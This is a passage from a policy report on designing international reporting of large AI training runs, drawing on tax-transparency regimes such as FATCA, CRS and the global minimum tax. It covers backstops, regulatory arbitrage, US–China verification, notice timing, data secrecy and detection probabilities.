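Withholding chips would work more slowly, though. A bank that refuses to report under FATCA loses part of the next US dividend it receives, but a country that can't buy new chips still has the ones it bought before. The pressure would grow as those chips wear out and other countries buy better ones. Withholding chips would also require a few supplier countries to agree to give up sales, while the United States could impose FATCA alone.

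Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers could get the same results with far less computing power or spread training over many sites. A country that could make its own advanced chips would also have less reason to comply.

### A backstop for missing reports

Under the minimum tax, another country can collect the top-up tax if a haven does not. Governments could design a similar rule for reports on training runs. The country that hosts the chips would have the first right to demand a report. If it didn't, the developer's home country could demand one, and if neither did, any country where the developer sells the model could. This design is an inference from the tax rules, not an existing proposal.

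In the earlier example, a Canadian developer trains a model in Malaysia. Malaysia would normally collect the report and give the developer a receipt. If Malaysia had no reporting law, Canada would ask for the report. If Canada had none either, the developer would have to file one before selling the model in, say, France. Member countries would use the same form and accept each other's receipts, so the developer would report only once.

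The EU's AI Act already works much like the last step, since developers must notify the Commission no matter where they trained the model. The Commission can fine developers or restrict sales, which serves the same purpose as the top-up tax.

A country that hosts AI training runs would have less reason to act first than a tax haven has under the minimum tax. Jersey earns money by collecting the top-up tax before Germany does, but Malaysia would earn nothing by collecting reports. It would still gain some control over the information, and companies there could deal with a local regulator instead of a foreign one. If they trusted that regulator to protect their secrets, they might ask for a local reporting law themselves.

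The table shows how far the backstop would reach in different cases.

| Case | Who could demand the report |
|---|---|
| The host country takes part | The host country |
| The host stays out, but the developer's home country takes part | The home country |
| Both stay out, and the developer sells the model in a member country | The member country, as a condition of sale |
| Both stay out, and the developer releases the model free online | Possibly nobody, though members could put conditions on local companies that offer it |
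| Both stay out, and the developer uses the model only at home | Nobody, but members could withhold chips |
| One country outside the agreement hosts the run, makes its own chips and keeps the model at home | Nobody, and withholding chips would have little effect |

The backstop would be strongest against a commercial developer that needs foreign customers. It would be useless against a secret military project in a country that made its own chips. It could also miss a commercial model that its developer used only internally, for instance to speed up its own research.

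The threat of exclusion from a market works only if the market is large. A developer might rather leave a small country than disclose a training run, but it would be much more reluctant to leave the whole EU. Small countries would therefore have to act together.

### Whether countries would compete to host unreported runs

A country that did not require reports on training runs might attract developers, as tax havens attract savers. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to places with fewer rules. It proposes that developers keep auditable records of how they train and test their models, and that countries make these records a condition of market access.

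Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* explains why such moves can benefit a company. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law gave it a better defence, and then offered the search service in Europe. A developer could similarly train a model in a country with no reporting law and sell it elsewhere. The host country may benefit too. The paper describes how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gaining well-paid jobs while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives.

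Large physical assets make it harder to escape regulation. A tax haven can register a shell company in an office, but the example run needs 30 megawatts of power and 20,000 chips, which would cost about $600 million at $30,000 each. Many small countries could supply that much electricity, but Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few small countries could provide that, and building the site would be impossible to hide.

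If a country outside the agreement already had large data centres for other customers, a developer could move a medium-sized run there by renting capacity instead of paying to build a data centre. Countries are therefore more likely to compete for runs just above the reporting threshold than for the largest ones.

A developer's incentive to move training to an unregulated country also depends on what a report leads to. Moving profits to a haven can save a company millions in tax, but avoiding a short report saves almost nothing unless the developer has something to hide or the report triggers expensive duties. Governments could reduce the incentive to move by keeping reports brief and confidential. If they used the reports to stop or delay training, unregulated countries would become much more attractive. These conclusions are inferences, because there is not yet an international duty to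 report training runs that a country could undercut.

Lancieri and colleagues note that when companies move to avoid regulation, governments often respond by extending their laws to activities abroad. A rule that required reports on any model sold in a country, wherever it was trained, would do this and remove much of the benefit of training in a haven. But if every country demanded a different report, developers would face confusing, overlapping duties. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to remain mostly fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation.

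### The United States and China

The backstop is hardest to apply to a country with its own developers, data centres, chip industry and large domestic market. The United States has all of these, although it depends on Taiwan to make most of its best chips. China has them too, but American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Other countries can influence companies in both countries, but can't easily force either government to report.

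China has cooperated more on tax transparency than the United States. It takes part in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), and the OECD rated it fully satisfactory in law and practice. This is only weak evidence of whether China would report training runs, because bank accounts reveal much less about a country's military or technological strength than training runs do.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as one of the main results of the May 2026 Beijing summit. Beijing announced them as a formal outcome, but Washington made no matching statement. The same source warns that each side may worry about the other's intentions, access to sensitive information and possible advantage.

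*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), whose authors come from the United States, China and Europe, examines how the two countries could check each other's promises. It proposes turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "we have declared every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" could in principle be true or false.

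The paper discusses three complementary ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some methods are much closer to use than others. It concludes that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, with help from public authorities and companies. The paper therefore supports joint research more than signing a treaty now.

Proposals differ widely in how much cooperation they require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to their plan because the two sides don't trust each other. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". By inference, a parallel approach to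 reporting could mean that each government collected reports under its own law and told the other only how many runs had taken place and roughly how large they were. That would give neither side proof, but it would create records that inspectors could check later if relations improved.

Reciprocity could work better between these two countries than it does for poor countries in the CRS, because each has many large runs to report and wants to know about the other's. But each may suspect that the other will declare its commercial runs and hide its military ones. An incomplete report from a military rival could create false confidence, whereas a Danish tax office is no worse off for receiving an incomplete file from a Swiss bank.

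The September 2026 statement by 21 countries and the European Commission asks UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so other countries may have to start international reporting without them. The signatories still have some influence. They include Germany, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The Commission can also restrict the sale of models in the EU. But the statement only calls for action and does not commit signatories to withhold chips or close their markets.

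### A reporting system without the United States

Experience with tax agreements gives some reason to think that an AI agreement could survive without full American participation. The CRS grew to 116 jurisdictions even though the United States stayed out, and the global minimum tax kept its members after American companies won an exemption. American pressure also made the CRS easier to set up, because FATCA had already forced banks to build reporting systems and governments to change their privacy laws. An American law on training runs could do the same for an international reporting system, even if the United States never joined it.

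If the United States stayed out, though, the gap would be much larger in AI reporting than in tax reporting. Most offshore wealth is outside the United States, so other countries can still exchange data on it. But American companies train many of the world's most advanced models, often in the United States. Without those training runs, the reports would cover mainly smaller developers and, if China took part, some Chinese ones. China would have little reason to take part if its main rival did not.

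How much a country's absence matters depends on the purpose of the reports. France can use Swiss bank data to collect tax even if it receives none from Florida. Likewise, a report on a model sold in France would help French regulators even if other runs went unreported. But if governments want assurance that no rival is secretly training a dangerous model, a single country with enough computing power can deny them that by staying out.

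An exemption like the one in the minimum tax would also do more damage in AI reporting than in tax. American multinationals still owe any domestic top-up taxes on the large profits they book abroad. The equivalent for AI would exempt American developers from reporting to countries where they sell their models, but not from reporting to countries that host their training runs. Since many of their largest runs take place in the United States, other governments would lose most of the information.

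Other countries could offer the United States concessions on inspections or on the details in each report, but they would need to keep the right to ask for a basic report before a model goes on sale. The US government might threaten retaliation, as it did over the undertaxed profits rule. It would have less to gain this time, because a basic report costs an American company far less than a tax on its foreign profits, and developers that sell large models in the EU already have to file one.

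## Differences in timing, secrecy and tolerance for error

A tax system can work well even if its reports arrive late and miss some of the money. The reports also rarely contain information that would endanger the country sending them. Reports on AI training runs would differ on all three points. The comparisons with AI below are inferences unless a source makes them.

### How late a tax report can be

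Countries exchange CRS data about nine months after the end of the calendar year. A record of interest paid on 1 January 2026 should reach the account holder's tax office by the end of September 2027, almost 21 months after the payment. The OECD's *Addendum to the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* puts the 2023 revision of the CRS into effect. It adds details to each record, such as whether the account is joint, but does not make the exchange earlier.

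Suppose the example run on 20,000 chips began on 1 January 2026 and ended 90 days later, on 31 March. Under the CRS timetable, other governments would learn of the run 18 months after it ended. By then the developer could have released the model and replaced it with a better one.

A tax office loses little by waiting, because the taxpayer still owes the money. Most CRS exchanges are legally based on the Council of Europe's *Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), a treaty under which countries can also help each other collect unpaid tax, including interest and fines. If someone owes €100 and the law charges 5% simple interest a year, a tax office that finds the account two years late can claim €110 plus a fine. A country can refuse to help if the request comes more than 15 years after the original enforcement order, and it may opt out of collecting other countries' taxes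 altogether. Because waiting is sometimes risky, the treaty also lets one country ask another to secure a taxpayer's assets while the taxpayer is still disputing the bill.

A late report on a training run can't repair the harm in the way a late tax report can. Someone may already have used the model in a cyberattack or copied its parameters, and no later payment would recover the copies. The report would still have some value, since regulators could test a model that was still in use and fine a developer that had broken the rules. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that checks should give "early and reliable" warning, where "early" means before a country has gained a meaningful advantage from breaking the agreement. A yearly exchange would often come too late for that.

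### Notice before training

An AI agreement could set a different timetable from the one used for tax. Banks report yearly because income tax is yearly and they have millions of accounts to process. Large training runs are few, and developers plan them well in advance. Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of giving notice then |
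|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The rough size of the model and the most computing available | The plan may change completely |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | The design and the amount of data | Compute is still quite uncertain |
| Small trial runs | 2–6 weeks before | Settings that work, and a better estimate of compute | The method may still change |
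| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final set-up and a reliable estimate | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| Starting the run | The first day | The first real measurements | The developer has already committed the money |
| Finishing the run | Usually 2–6 months after the start | The exact compute | It is too late to prevent anything |

Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer first notify the regulator when it commits the chips. They place this three to four weeks before training in their summary, but between a few days and two weeks before in their detailed timetable. The notice would give the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected completion date. The developer would send a fuller report after training and another when the final model was ready.

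The regulator would learn little about the model's dangers from the first notice, because the model would not exist yet. The notice would mainly help the regulator prepare. If it takes four weeks to set up tests and find experts, the notice has to arrive at least four weeks before the model is finished. The regulator could also ask questions before training began, but it would need a separate power to stop the run.

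The EU's two-week rule is less precise about timing, because the two weeks can start before the model reaches the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, they can start when "it becomes known that it will be met", and developers and regulators could disagree about when a developer knew. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's view that large runs involve "the upfront allocation of compute resources", which means developers can anticipate reaching the threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

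If the developer of the example run knew two weeks before the start that the run would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission by the day training began. The run would pass 10²⁵ on day 15, so a developer that claimed not to have known until then could wait until day 29, when the run would be almost a third complete. Notice that late would still give the Commission two months to prepare tests, but it would be of little use for preventing the run.

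Some developers may stop doing separate training runs and update their models continuously, so there would be no starting date. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a training plan they expect will pass the threshold within a set period.

Cloud providers could give early notice too. If they had to report customers that reached a tenth of the EU threshold, the customer in the example would trigger a report on the second day. The report would be useful only if governments passed it on within days.

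Undeclared runs are harder to find in time. Erben and colleagues propose comparing a model's test results with its declared compute and investigating models that perform unusually well. A regulator can do this only once it has access to the finished model, and a developer that kept the model secret would avoid the test.

### How governments protect exchanged tax data

Under the Council of Europe treaty, a country that receives tax data must keep it as secret as information it collects under its own law. Only the officials, courts and supervisory bodies that deal with taxes may use the data, though they can reveal it in open court. The receiving country needs the sender's permission to use the data for another purpose or pass it to a third country.

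The CRS also restricts each country to data on its own residents. This rule would be hard to apply to AI. A Dane's bank account mostly concerns the Danish tax office, but a dangerous model could harm people in countries with no connection to the developer. All of those countries could reasonably ask for the report.

The tax treaty does not oblige a country to supply information that would reveal a trade secret. This exception rarely matters for a bank balance, but a developer could claim it for almost everything in a training report. An AI agreement would therefore need a short list of facts that nobody could withhold as trade secrets. The tax treaty has a comparable rule for bank secrecy, which stops a government from refusing a request simply because a bank holds the information.

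Secrecy rules do not prevent theft. In July 2019, the media received a large amount of data that hackers had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency. Tax Notes reported that the leak affected about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died. The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) confirms that the stolen files included CRS data from other countries. The Global Forum suspended exchanges with Bulgaria and sent a team of security experts.

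Switzerland was due to send Bulgaria account data for 2018 that September. It withheld the data until Bulgaria had repaired its systems and the Global Forum had approved the repairs, according to International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*. The breach also affected the separate exchange of multinationals' country-by-country reports. Diacron's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020) explains that Bulgaria still had to send these reports but would not receive any.

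The threat of being cut off from other countries' data gives a tax office a good reason to improve its security, and an AI agreement could use the same penalty. But suspending a country's access protects only future reports. The Global Forum assesses each country's security before that country receives any CRS data, so Bulgaria had presumably passed that check before the breach.

### Why training reports are more sensitive

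A leaked report on a training run could do more damage than a leaked bank record, which can embarrass its owner or attract criminals. Competitors would learn how much a developer was spending and roughly when to expect its next model. A foreign military could use the report to estimate how much computing power the country had. Thieves would learn which building was going to contain the model's parameters. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reports that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities.

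They describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security, which has also hindered arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisations that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

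The trade-off is less severe if other countries already know what a report would reveal. Satellite images can show the largest data centres, and companies often announce them. Other countries may therefore know where such a site is, but the timing and size of the training runs inside it are often secret.

More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose 100 governments received every report and each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

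### Ways to share less

Sharing full reports makes it easiest to compare them, as in the earlier example of the Canadian developer and its Malaysian landlord. Sending full reports only to the countries directly involved in a run would reduce the risk of leaks, but other countries would then learn nothing about the run.

Governments could instead exchange national totals. Canada might report that its developers had completed four runs above the threshold, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP altogether. This would show roughly how fast AI development was growing without revealing any sites. However, Malaysia could not tell whether the run at the Malaysian landlord's data centre was one of the four. A total would also give little protection in a country with only one large developer, because it would be that company's figure.

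Yes-or-no answers would reveal even less. Harack and colleagues describe how two rival governments could set up a data centre in a neutral place and both inspect its hardware. One government would supply its records, and the other a program to check them. Confidential computing, a feature of chips such as Nvidia's H100, could let the program run without showing either side the other's data. The governments would learn only whether the records complied with the agreement. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle give the same answer without anyone sharing the records, but it still takes too much computation to use on a large scale.

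If the program could not reach a judgement, human assessors could examine parts of the records and report only a yes or no for each judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments inspect sensitive source code under tight physical controls. People are a greater risk than computers in one respect, because their memories cannot be erased. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company.

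A "yes" would still apply only to the records the government had supplied. It could confirm that a list of runs was consistent with the records of a known data centre, but it could not rule out another data centre missing from the list.

An international inspectorate could receive the full reports and tell governments only about totals and suspicious discrepancies. It could compare the Canadian developer's report with the Malaysian landlord's, which governments could not do if they exchanged only totals. But rival states would have to trust its staff, and its database would be an obvious target for spies. Each country could keep control of its most sensitive details, such as exact locations, and let the inspectorate examine them there.

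Delaying disclosure is another way to protect secrets. A developer could deposit an encrypted report before training and provide the key after releasing the model, when the report would be less sensitive. Harack and colleagues note that the party under inspection generally prefers a longer delay and the inspecting party a shorter one. A sealed report would prevent the developer from changing its account later, but it would give no early warning. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to send the inspectorate a brief notice before training and keep the technical details sealed until later.

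### Missing money and missing runs

Automatic exchange closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. This was a success because the tax Denmark recovered is no less valuable for the 30% still missing. Finding 70% of undeclared training runs could be a failure, since a single missed run might produce the model that governments were trying to prevent.

Suppose developers carry out ten undeclared runs, and inspectors have a 70% chance of finding each one. If the detections are independent, the chance of finding all ten is:

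0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

| Chance of finding each run | Chance of finding all of three runs | Chance of finding all of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Detections may not be independent in practice. If all ten runs took place at the same hidden site, inspectors might find either all of them (a 70% chance) or none (a 30% chance). If detections were independent, missing all ten would be extremely unlikely.

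The Danish figure measures how much of the tax gap closed, including through changes in taxpayers' behaviour. It isn't a detection rate, so the calculation doesn't predict how well AI inspectors would do. Most undeclared runs might be harmless, but the developer of a dangerous model would probably try hardest to hide it, so undeclared runs could be more dangerous than average.

False alarms can also do harm. A tax office that charges someone because of a bank's mistake can refund the money. But if a regulator wrongly stopped the example run for a week, the developer would lose about $3 million in computing time at the cost given earlier. A false accusation against a rival government could do more harm, especially if that government left the agreement in response.

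### What the reports are for

How much error is acceptable depends on what governments want from the reports. If they mainly want to know how many large runs take place and how quickly the runs are growing, a system that misses 30% of large runs can still be very useful, as long as governments remember that the missing runs are not a random sample.

Reports can also give governments early warning of new capabilities. Erben and colleagues mention learning "what is coming down the pipeline" as one possible purpose of a threshold. Suppose five developers are preparing runs of similar size and governments have a 70% chance of learning about each in time. The chance of learning about at least one is then 99.8%, again assuming independence. Governments could learn from a single report that a new generation of models was coming, but not who else was training one. The warning would also fail if the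 developer furthest ahead kept its run secret.

Deterrence can also work with imperfect detection. A company that hid three runs would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once, even though inspectors would have only a 34% chance of finding all three. That could deter a company that risked a large fine or losing an important market. The Danish results fit this reasoning: the gap closed mainly because owners brought money home or declared it, and much less because of audits. A government that expected a military advantage from a secret run would be harder to deter, which is a particular problem between the United States and China.

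Harack and colleagues add that verification lets countries prove that they are keeping an agreement. Other countries have demanded more certainty when violations would be more dangerous. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades.

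The tax model therefore suits maintaining general awareness of training runs and deterring commercial developers. It could also provide early warning if reports arrived before or during training. Enforcing a ban on dangerous runs would require much more, because inspectors would have to find nearly every violation, including those at hidden sites, and governments would have to act before a run finished.

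Routine reports could still make a ban easier to enforce. Harack and colleagues point out that the more computing power a country can account for, the less it has left for secret work. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 800,000, the other 200,000 are enough for ten runs like the example at once. If inspectors can account for 990,000, the remaining 10,000 could still complete one such run, but it would take 180 days instead of 90. Both calculations assume inspectors know how many chips the country has.
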